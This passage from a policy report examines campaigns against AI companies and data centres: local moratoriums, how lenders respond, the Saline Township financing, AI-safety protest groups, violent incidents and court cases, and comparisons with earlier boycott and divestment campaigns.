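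Many places adopted a moratorium before anyone had proposed a data centre there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several, including Harpersville in Alabama, which acted after developers approached neighbouring towns, and Independence County in Arkansas, whose moratorium runs through 2031. These moratoriums don't delay any current project, but they remove sites that developers might have wanted later. Developers have also begun to sue. Hill County in Texas rescinded its one-year ban after a lawsuit, according to TechRadar.

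The SemiAnalysis audit is consistent with the trackers, because most of the projects they list failed over a particular permit or rezoning rather than a general moratorium. The audit also left out a statewide pause in Texas. New York has paused new hyperscale (very large) data centres for a year. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Statewide pauses can block many sites at once, so if more states impose them, the audit's low figure will soon be out of date.

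### What the banks changed

*How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, August 2026) looked at six of the biggest backers of data centres: JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America. It found that local opposition was not slowing them down, but was making them rethink how they managed risk.

Lenders can hold back money until a project has its permits. Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026) describes a loan to the data-centre company CyrusOne, part of which can fund new construction only once all permits and leases are in place. If residents block the permit, the lender has lost little, and the developer bears the cost of the land and planning. Lenders also withheld more than half of the Dakota Access loan pending a government permit. Under such terms, residents who persuade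 a council to refuse a permit also stop the funding that depends on it, without having to persuade the bank.

Lenders can also charge for the risk. A senior banker at a foreign lender told the same reporters that investors were getting comfortable with pricing possible cancellations. Suppose a lender sees a 5 per cent chance that opposition will stop a project after the loan is paid out, and expects to lose a fifth of its money if that happens. It then needs to charge an extra 1 per cent of the loan, or $10 million on $1 billion. The owner of a data centre with a long lease to a large cloud company can usually afford that.

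In October the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI), a partnership with banks and insurers, published its *Data Centres and AI Services Sector Brief* (2026). The brief is meant to give a bank's departments a common understanding of the sector and help them engage with clients and screen transactions. Such guidance could lead a bank to ask a client harder questions about water or power. Both the brief and the six banks' response treat opposition as a risk to manage within the business, and neither amounts to a withdrawal.

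A small bank may have more to fear from a boycott than a large one. Residents of Franklin County, Missouri, called for a boycott of the local Bank of Washington over a data centre, and at least one customer closed her account. American Banker's *Missouri bank faces call for boycott over data-center controversy* could not establish how many joined, but judged that even small banks can suffer when people think they have taken sides. Bank of Washington depends on business from the same residents who object to the project, whereas losing every customer in the county would barely affect JPMorgan.

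### Why Blue Owl left Saline Township, and who replaced it

Related Digital, a property developer, is building a data centre campus of more than a gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan. Oracle will lease it and use it to supply OpenAI. In September 2025 the township's board refused to rezone the farmland. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks. Residents continued to object, but Fortune reports that construction went ahead.

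In December the Financial Times reported that talks with Blue Owl, which had been expected to invest its own money and arrange about $10 billion in financing, had stalled. Axios reported that the firm had walked away (*Data center project in Saline hits financing snag*, 2025). The reported reasons were tighter lending terms, Oracle's growing debt and the risk of construction delays (w.media, *Oracle scrambles to calm nerves after stocks fall*, 2025). Oracle disputed the story, saying that Related Digital had chosen the best of several competing investors and that the talks were on schedule (Bloomberg, *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track*, 2025).

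Saline's residents probably contributed little to Blue Owl's departure. Of the three reasons for it, local opposition could have affected only the risk of delay. The township had already settled by then, which removed the most obvious source of delay, though questions about electricity and water remained. The other two reasons would have applied to an Oracle data centre even in a town that welcomed it. There is no report that campaigners had approached Blue Owl.

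The developer needed about four months to complete the financing without Blue Owl. In April 2026 Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone said they had the money they needed, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). The cost had risen to $16 billion. Blackstone and Related Digital provided the equity, and funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO anchored the debt, according to *Related Digital and Blackstone Finance $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026), by Blackstone's law firm, Simpson Thacher.

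The replacement met some difficulty. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reported that Blackstone put in only half of what it had first considered, and that the $14 billion of debt Bank of America had planned as a construction loan would instead be tied to a bond sale. It attributed investors' caution to doubts about both the project and Oracle.

The new debt also gives campaigners fewer opportunities to apply pressure. Huntingdon Life Sciences nearly closed because its loan fell due while banks were afraid to renew it. The Saline debt is long-term and fixed-rate, so the owners may not need new financing for many years.

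### Opposing a site and opposing a company

Residents who defeat a data centre get what they wanted even if the developer builds it in the next county, but a campaign against the AI company that would have used it may achieve only a delay. If Saline had stopped its data centre, OpenAI would have lost a little over a gigawatt of planned capacity, roughly 3 per cent of what SemiAnalysis expects the industry to add in 2027. Oracle could then have looked for another site.

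Opponents of a data centre often don't know which company will use it. In Culpeper County, Virginia, the planning commission rejected a $12 billion project in 2024 while people could only guess that Google or Meta might use it. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which some states have begun to restrict. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) names the lack of transparency as a key local concern. Secrecy angers residents, but it protects the AI company, because campaigners can't follow a tenant from site to site if they don't know who it is.

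Moving a data centre to avoid opposition is getting harder. By the middle of 2026, Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. When Google proposed a data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the city of Superior, across the border in Wisconsin, adopted its own one-year moratorium. National organisers have also joined in. Saul Levin, a former director of the coalition for a Green New Deal, set up a group chat for opponents of data centres that now has about 350 members (Yoder, 2026, *Climate activists take on a new foe*).

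If opposition became strong enough everywhere, it would slow the whole industry, though not every company equally. The main markets have almost no vacant capacity, so a developer that already has long leases can keep working, while a newcomer has to bid for whatever is left. People who want to slow AI development as a whole might accept that result, but a campaign against OpenAI or Anthropic in particular could protect its target from competition.

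## Violence, policing and lawsuits around protest against AI companies

Most residents who fight a data centre object to what it would do to their town. Other groups oppose the AI companies themselves, mainly because they fear that people could lose control of a very capable AI system. These groups disagree about what to demand and whether members may break the law.

### What the groups want and what they allow

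PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. It lobbies, organises protests and forbids its members to do anything illegal. Two early participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to go further, and Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

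In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which demands an end to the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most tasks) and of anything more capable. The group allows civil disobedience, such as blocking an office door and waiting for the police, but says it has always been nonviolent.

ControlAI lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes ControlAI's main achievement as a statement on the risk of human extinction that British MPs and Lords signed. Evitable, founded by the AI researcher David Krueger, aims to inform and organise the public. Krueger has urged people to take nonviolent direct action, and Stop AI's press coordinator described Stop AI and Evitable as loosely affiliated.

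Relations between the groups can be bad. In 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference and called the chair of the trust that oversees Anthropic a murderer. Another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who also warns about the dangers of AI.

### The threat that locked down OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a fellow member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, and that it had warned the authorities and AI companies about him.

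No attack followed, and Kirchner disappeared. A judge issued a warrant for him the same day, but because he had missed a hearing about an earlier blockade, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. Members of Stop AI said in 2026 that they had not seen him since. No court has heard the allegations about the threat.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

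Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in.

In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that a Texas man travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and a security guard. He could be sentenced to 19 years to life on the state charges, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Suspect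 in Molotov attack at Sam Altman’s California home set to appear*.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). His public defender had called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and later said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

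Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives. He had also reportedly written about AI causing human extinction. If these accounts are right, the motive was political, though psychosis could affect how responsible he was for acting on it.

His links to the groups were slight. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

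Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over gunfire near Altman's home. They had no reported connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) said it was unclear whether the shooting was related to Altman.

### Shots at a councillor's door

The same week, on the night of 6 April, a gunman fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a proposed data centre. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reported that the gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son, who were unharmed, and that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

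Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI helped investigate, according to WFYI (2026). The note makes the motive fairly clear, but there is no public evidence that the gunman belonged to any group. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described the shooting as the first violence in a widespread local opposition. Gibson continued to support the project.

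By September, other officials were reporting threats over data centres, and police were arresting residents at public meetings (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*). A single count of "data centre incidents" would be misleading, because an arrest at a meeting and a shooting have little in common except the subject of the dispute.

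### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows PauseAI and Stop AI, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign about AI, and that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment.

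Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that campaigners have warned of climate catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and that political organising may give angry people something better to do. The comparison with climate activism is weaker than it looks, because AI activists often describe a danger only a few years away and a handful of executives who could prevent it. This makes attacking one executive seem more useful than it would to someone worried about the climate.

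Weiss-Blatt is probably right that the message matters, since Moreno-Gama seems to have taken it seriously. But to blame the groups, we would have to know what he would have done without them. He could have found the same ideas in a bestselling book, and the one group he is known to have asked about violence told him not to discuss it on the forum.

Some people in the field have talked carelessly about violence. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with John Sherman soon after hiring him to lead its public engagement, because he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. After the attack on Altman, however, Transformer found that open approval came mostly from ordinary social media users, while people who worked on AI safety quickly condemned the attack.

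That limits the radical flank effect, at least in the form it took around Huntingdon. SHAC's open campaigners could benefit from fear of the underground, and some admitted they did. PauseAI had to spend the days after the firebombing denying any part in it, just as Elmore was preparing for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. But the peaceful protests have continued to grow. The march in San Francisco in July 2026 drew hundreds of people (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*).

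### The blockades in court

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. In the first verdict, in June 2026, a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*).

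Kaufmyn had hoped to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer wanted Altman to testify because he had spoken publicly about how badly AI could turn out. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman a subpoena on stage at a theatre, but the court quashed it the next month, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

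The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, out of a possible maximum of one year. She began serving the sentence in August, aged 69. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reported that she was thought to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group and stressed that the protest was nonviolent.

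The sentence was not unusually harsh. Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (2026) reported that, in the same month, seven activists who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over the war in Gaza got 30 days and fines of $1,000. The jury also did not punish Kaufmyn for her opinions, because the police had offered her a lawful place to express them a few feet away.

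Police booked Reichstadter into jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Membership in a small group like Stop AI can be hard to determine. The group later said it had removed him and Kirchner in 2025, yet Reichstadter spoke at its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial.

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office to protest over jobs, water use and the company's political influence. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported 13 arrests after two hours. As at Nasdaq in November, police arrested people for occupying or blocking a building.

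### The Philadelphia bulletin

Police have also monitored people who took no part in blockades. In December 2025 an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned that "domestic violent extremists" were likely to be interested in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the confidential bulletin, which the centre had sent to police agencies across the country, and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

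In the bulletin, the centre admitted "a lack of specific information" about any plan to attack data centres in the area. It relied on news reports and social media posts, including one by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the war on thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk, and so treated some constitutionally protected activity as a possible warning of terrorism.

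Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected that critics of data centres were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns". Pennsylvania has made this mistake before, and its governor apologised in 2010 after the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

Later events gave the police some support. Within four months, Gibson's door had 13 bullet holes in it. Moreno-Gama had also used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on PauseAI's server, a reference to the same fictional war in *Dune*. But references to the novel are a poor warning sign. If 10,000 people joke about it online and one turns violent, police who watch them all are watching 9,999 harmless people. The direct threats that callers reported in November 2025 were far better evidence.

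### New laws and the terrorism label

Several states have passed or considered tougher penalties for offences at "critical infrastructure", a category that earlier laws often used to protect pipelines. One such act, the West Virginia Legislature's *HB 3504* (2025), punishes damage, trespass, and conspiracy to trespass if the trespass then happens. It covers "physical or virtual" systems so vital that losing them would seriously weaken security, the economy or public health. A prosecutor could argue that a large data centre qualifies, though a court might disagree if the centre only trains AI models.

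Hawaii's *SB 2377* (2026) would make it a felony to damage critical infrastructure, including broadband networks. Illinois's *SB3093* (2026) would extend an offence of trespassing at nuclear plants to other facilities, but only for people who intend damage. Neither bill's summary mentions data centres. ALEC, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, offers a *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* that sets higher penalties for sabotage and for acts committed "with terrorist intent", and exempts lawful protest.

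Protesters' legal risk depends heavily on how a law defines damage. The *US Protest Law Tracker*, maintained by the civil-liberties organisation ICNL, describes a 2021 Arkansas law that does not define it. Under that law, protesters who hold a peaceful sit-in at a pipeline site and paint slogans on building materials could face up to 20 years in prison.

A federal bill from June 2026 is aimed more directly at data centres. It would let owners of critical infrastructure keep anti-drone weapons to protect their buildings, but would not raise the penalty for protest. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the bill followed investors' warnings of domestic terrorism against data centres.

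So far, officials have used the language of terrorism mostly in intelligence work and proposed laws. None of the federal or state charges announced against Moreno-Gama were for terrorism, although the FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious".

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has put legal pressure on critics who had broken no law. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed documents from at least seven non-profits that had questioned its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics.

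That was a reasonable question for Encode, an advocacy group that had supported part of Musk's case in court. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had also asked for his private messages about a California bill on AI safety, which had little to do with Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said that he had no connection to Musk and that insurers refused to cover his group because of the dispute. If so, the subpoena drove insurers away from a critic, roughly as SHAC had driven them away from Huntingdon, though this time nobody had asked them to stay away. A group with one or two employees may have to stop its other work to deal with a dispute over documents that a large company can pay lawyers to argue for months.

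### How far this resembles the response to SHAC

The response to protest against AI companies partly resembles Britain's early response to SHAC. In both cases, the authorities began with ordinary criminal law and court orders that kept activists away from a company's buildings, investors or companies asked for more protection, and police used a label broad enough to cover peaceful protesters. In Britain, that label was "domestic extremism".

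SHAC's supporters attacked or threatened hundreds of people over many years, and businesses could make this stop by dropping Huntingdon. In April 2026, by contrast, banks and suppliers were offered no such way to stop the attacks, and no evidence connects the attacks to an organised campaign. A law like Britain's 2005 Act would have added little in either case, because attempted murder and shooting at a house were already serious crimes.

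Britain also acted later, setting up its national police units only after years of attacks on SHAC's targets, whereas the Philadelphia centre issued its warning before the attacks on the homes of an AI executive and an Indianapolis councillor. The security argument for acting early is that a lone attacker may give little notice, and that the list prosecutors describe put other executives at risk. This justifies guarding people at risk and following up threats quickly, but not collecting posts by people who dislike data centres, which takes up investigators' time and may discourage lawful criticism.

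Police also need activists' help. In November 2025 Stop AI reported one of its own founders to the police, whereas SHAC's organisers are not known to have reported any of their own. Activists will be less willing to report one another if they expect the police to treat the whole group as extremists.

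## What the campaigns achieved, compared

The table compares nine campaigns and treats local opposition to data centres as a tenth.

| Target | Demand | Whom campaigners pressed | Who withdrew | Who replaced them | Outcome | Legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacMillan Bloedel, to 1998 | End clearcutting | Timber buyers | Scott Paper UK; others threatened to | None reported | Company agreed to phase it out | Over 700 arrests at blockades |
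| J.P. Stevens, 1976–80 | A union contract | Banks and insurers | Some shared directors, no known lender | Not needed | Contract at ten plants | Labour law limited the union's tactics |
| Huntingdon, 1999–2014 | Closure | Financiers, suppliers, customers | Over 250 firms | Other firms, a US investor, the British government | Survived | New offences, long prison terms |
| Dakota Access, 2016–17 | Stop the pipeline | Lenders | Three banks | Buyers of their loan shares | Opened about five months late | $345 million judgment against Greenpeace, which plans to appeal |
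| Carmichael, 2014–21 | Stop the mine | Banks, insurers, contractors | Many banks, dozens of insurers | The mine's owner, other insurers | Opened at about a sixth of the planned size | Suit against a campaigner, new protest offence |
| Elbit's British business, from 2020 | Closure | Landlords, suppliers, insurers, a bank | A few firms, by the group's count | Probably other firms | Still operating | Ban under terrorism law, prison terms |
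| OpenAI, 2026 | Several | Customers | An unknown number of users | New users | Pentagon contract amended, growth continued | None reported |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Stop the share sale | Banks, pension funds | None known | Not needed | Record sale went ahead | At least 13 arrests |
| Unit 8200, 2024–25 | End Microsoft's work for Israel's military | Microsoft | Microsoft, in part | Reportedly Amazon | Recordings apparently moved elsewhere | Arrests |
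| Data centre sites, 2025–26 | Refuse the site | Local officials | Developers, from many projects | Other sites | Many sites blocked, total capacity still growing | Local bans, developers' lawsuits |

Business partners withdrew, at least in part, in six of the first nine campaigns. Four campaigns tried to close a company or stop a project altogether (Huntingdon, Elbit, Dakota Access and Carmichael), and none succeeded.

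Campaigners had more success against small targets. Ellefsen and Busher list two rabbit farms among the businesses that British activists closed in the 1990s. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign to close a business has to do harm equal to its entire profit, and a few dozen determined people can do that much harm to a farm.

Opponents of data centres are an apparent exception to the pattern. They have stopped projects worth billions of dollars, but they only need to keep a project out of one place, and they put pressure on a council, whose permit the developer cannot get from anyone else.

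### How well the conditions fit

The amount of business a supplier or financier stood to lose is a better guide to whether it left than to what happened to the target. Huntingdon's brokers and Elbit's recruiter gave up little by leaving. Anthropic's banks would have given up at least $550 million in fees between them, and none is known to have left. Siemens is an exception, since it kept a railway contract that was tiny by its standards. So is the chairman of the Seamen's Bank for Savings, who stayed on the Stevens board through months of picketing.

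The best guide to whether a target survived is whether it could replace what it lost. Huntingdon replaced nearly everything. Carmichael's owner had enough money for only part of its mine and built that part. But the ability to find replacements doesn't explain why companies made concessions. Stevens signed a contract although no lender is known to have left it, and OpenAI changed its Pentagon agreement within three days, before cancelled subscriptions could have hurt it much. A company may concede something that matters little to it just to end the trouble.

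Timing mattered most in the two fossil-fuel cases. Carmichael was left with a gap in its budget when banks refused to lend. Dakota Access lost no funding when banks sold their shares of a loan that was already in place. Anthropic's share sale fits this pattern less well. A company needs banks and buyers more than usual during a sale, yet the campaign had no visible effect. This may be because the petition came late, but the fees and the demand for the shares are equally plausible explanations.

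The companies that conceded something could all stay in business afterwards. But a modest demand was not enough by itself to win a concession. New York City's comptroller, who had little leverage, asked Anthropic only to pause its sale, and Anthropic went ahead with it.

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially when the conditions occur together. For example, the campaigns to close Huntingdon and Elbit also involved the most intimidation and damage. They may have failed because closure is too much to ask of a company, or because the tactics gave the government a reason to side with the company. Studies of many firms can answer some of these questions better.

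### When shareholders sell

In the 1980s many investors sold their shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for an effect on the value of those companies. They used an event study, which compares how a share price moved around an announcement with how it would otherwise be expected to move. They tested ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), from the Dutch business school TIAS.

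They found little discernible effect on the banks and companies involved, which they attributed to South Africa's small share of those companies' business. The pressure may still have made companies leave. A company with almost nothing at stake in a country can leave at little cost, just as a bank can drop a small client, and its share price will barely move whether it leaves or stays.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated that divestment in the United States raises a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company with $1 billion of capital would pay an extra $44,000 a year.

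A simple model shows why the figure is so small. Let *f* be the fraction of investors' money that shuns the targeted companies, *d* those companies' share of the market, and *ρ* the correlation between their returns and those of other companies. The extra return they must offer is proportional to

*f / (1 − f) × d × (1 − ρ²).*

The first term measures how many unwanted shares the remaining investors must absorb, relative to their own money. The last term is the part of the shares' risk that other shares don't already carry. It is small because the share prices of large groups of companies tend to rise and fall together, so investors readily swap one group for another.

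Berk and van Binsbergen's formula depends on the same three quantities. They put *f* at less than 2 per cent and *d* at about a quarter. Raising *f* from 2 to 80 per cent multiplies the first term by almost 200, which would turn 0.44 basis points into nearly 0.9 of a percentage point. This fits their conclusion that divestment would need more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund follows.

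The calculation concerns large groups of shares and may not hold for a single small company. Huntingdon's shares lost more than 90% of their value in a year, but the company kept its laboratories open, because shareholders who sell their shares take no money out of the company.

### When banks stop lending

When a loan comes due, the borrower has to repay it or find another lender. Banks are harder to replace than shareholders, because a bank that has lent to a company for years knows its business, while a new one has to investigate and may wonder why the old one left. So a lender's exit can matter where a shareholder's doesn't, provided the lender is refusing to lend more. A bank that sells its share of an existing loan, as three did at Dakota Access, is in much the same position as a shareholder who sells.

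Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, tested this on coal. They identified 82 banks with policies against financing coal and tracked the borrowing of 486 coal companies from 2005 to 2021. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 by how much coal financing it ruled out. At full strength, the Japanese bank MUFG's policy scores 0.14 and Barclays' scores 0.93.

They then calculated each company's exposure from the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before these policies existed, so a company could not have picked its banks with the policies in mind. A company that had raised half its money through each of those two banks would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.54. Green and Vallee compared companies of similar size in the same country and year, so a national carbon tax or a fall in local demand should not distort the result.

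A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher raised about 20 per cent less debt a year. Small companies and mining companies lost the most. Green and Vallee found no sign that borrowers formed new relationships with banks that still financed coal, or that they sold more shares instead. After 2015, a coal-fired power plant whose owner had the higher exposure was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year. If 2 per cent of plants would otherwise have closed, the higher exposure would raise that to 2.8 per cent. The working paper estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers that estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

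Green and Vallee find that companies cut their borrowing from banks with strict coal policies more than from banks with lenient ones in the same year. Falling demand for credit would not produce that difference, so this is a good answer to the objection that banks gave up coal because their coal clients were already shrinking. A more serious weakness is that five banks account for 88 per cent of the weight in the estimate, so the result depends heavily on what was happening to those banks' clients.

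Other studies of lending found much smaller effects. *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, by Haushalter and colleagues (2023), examined earlier policies against lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. On average, neither lending nor mining changed meaningfully. Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme that pushed some banks to drop certain clients, which found that those clients fully replaced their lost loans.

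The results are compatible if a campaign works only when banks follow their own policies and enough of them leave. On average, banks did not follow their policies on mountaintop mining. The banks that adopted coal policies had been providing 60 per cent of the industry's debt. Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to step in when someone refuses to fund a profitable project, which is probably true when only a few refuse.

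A single-company campaign rarely drives away 60 per cent of the possible lenders, so Green and Vallee's results support campaigns that change a bank's rules for a whole industry more than campaigns that ask it to drop one client. The Carmichael campaign did some of both, because several banks ruled out lending to an entire coal basin. The effect can also take years to appear. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said his company was "really well supported" by its banks, but by 2023 he said outside funding was increasingly difficult to attract.

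### Protests, boycotts and Tesla

Protest can lower a company's share price a little even when nobody divests. Between 1962 and 1990 the New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies for which daily share prices are available. From 20 days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares fell short of their expected return by an average of 1 to 1.5 per cent, depending on the method of averaging. Excluding protests that coincided with other company news, the shortfall was 0.4 to 1 per cent.

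Protests about labour or consumer issues lowered share prices more than other protests did, as did protests with longer newspaper coverage. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference, though the boycott test is weak because only 7 per cent of the protests had one. A 1 per cent fall takes $100 million off the market value of a $10 billion company. Its managers may care about that, but the fall doesn't reduce the company's cash.

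A boycott reduces a company's income unless other customers make up for it. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used payment-card data covering about 20 per cent of American consumption to study 116 occasions when companies took a controversial social stance. They inferred people's views partly from their donations. In the month after a widely known stance, the donors most opposed to it spent 12 per cent less at the company and those most in favour spent 19 per cent more. Both effects faded but were still present a year later.

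If every customer reacted as strongly as these donors, a stance would reduce a company's revenue only if opponents accounted for more than 61 per cent of its sales (19 ÷ 31). On average, the stances raised revenue. These figures don't apply directly to a company under attack from campaigners, because it may not have chosen a stance. Still, when the Seamen's Bank defied the textile union, it too lost some depositors and gained others.

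Tesla illustrates how many sales a company can lose when the customers offended are its best ones. Democrats bought far more Teslas than Republicans did, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, became a prominent supporter of Republican causes. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, without his political activities, Tesla would have sold between 1 and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022, when he completed his purchase of Twitter, to April 2025. Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars there in that period, so by this estimate it lost 40 to 45 per cent of its potential sales.

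The estimate comes from comparing Democratic and Republican counties. Before October 2022, Democratic counties were moving towards Tesla faster, and afterwards the trend reversed. The simplest statistical comparison requires the two groups to have been moving in parallel beforehand. They were not, so Gillingham and colleagues used two other methods. One assumed that the old trend would have continued in a straight line, and the other compared Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties.

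The two methods gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but each rests on an assumption that may be wrong. The rapid early trend could have flattened regardless of what Musk did, and rivals' new models may have appealed to Democrats in particular. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the figure of a million cars.

An organised campaign can't have caused most of that loss, because the period was largely over when protests at Tesla showrooms spread in 2025. People can stop buying a product because they dislike its owner, without anyone asking them to. IZA, a German economics institute, reports an estimate of at least 6,500 lost sales in Germany in the first half of 2025, after Musk endorsed the far-right AfD party. Advertisements for used Teslas showed no partisan difference, so existing owners did not react in the same way. It is easier to refuse a new car than to get rid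 of an old one, just as banks found it easier to refuse new loans than to get rid of existing ones.

Tesla has since recovered part of the loss. Condon (2026), in *Tesla sales jumped last quarter*, reported that worldwide deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 were 25 per cent higher than a year earlier, helped by cheaper models and high fuel prices. American sales were still down by an estimated 20 per cent, partly because a tax break had ended. In Germany, sales in May were up 300 per cent from a very low base, but in August n-tv's *Schlechtes Musk-Image lässt Teslas Marktanteil schrumpfen* (2026) reported a study that attributed Tesla's shrinking market share to Musk's image. Tesla survived a loss of customers far larger than any that QuitGPT can plausibly have caused OpenAI.

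### Why success is hard to measure

People remember the Huntingdon campaign because it was frightening and nearly worked. Campaigns that ended after a few pickets are seldom written about, which makes the method look more powerful than it is. But a supplier that gives in to the first letter also leaves no campaign to write about, which has the opposite effect. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts that activists will seek out such suppliers. The newspaper data on protests have a similar selection problem, because protesters tended to choose large companies that were already performing badly.

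Activists usually count the withdrawals, and they have reason to count generously. They also tend not to subtract firms that later return. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarises interviews with moderate SHAC activists and Huntingdon executives, and reports that businesses began to reconnect with Huntingdon as the government cracked down on the militants. The total of more than 250 departures is therefore probably higher than the number of partners Huntingdon lost for good.

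Firms also have reasons to misreport why they left. According to Faunalytics, many of Huntingdon's former partners said they had acted on ethical grounds, while Huntingdon's side said they had been afraid. A bank that admits to fear invites more threats, and Huntingdon had its own reasons to stress intimidation. The firms that came back are better evidence. They had probably left out of fear, since doing business with Huntingdon had become safer by the time they returned, while animal testing had become no more ethical.

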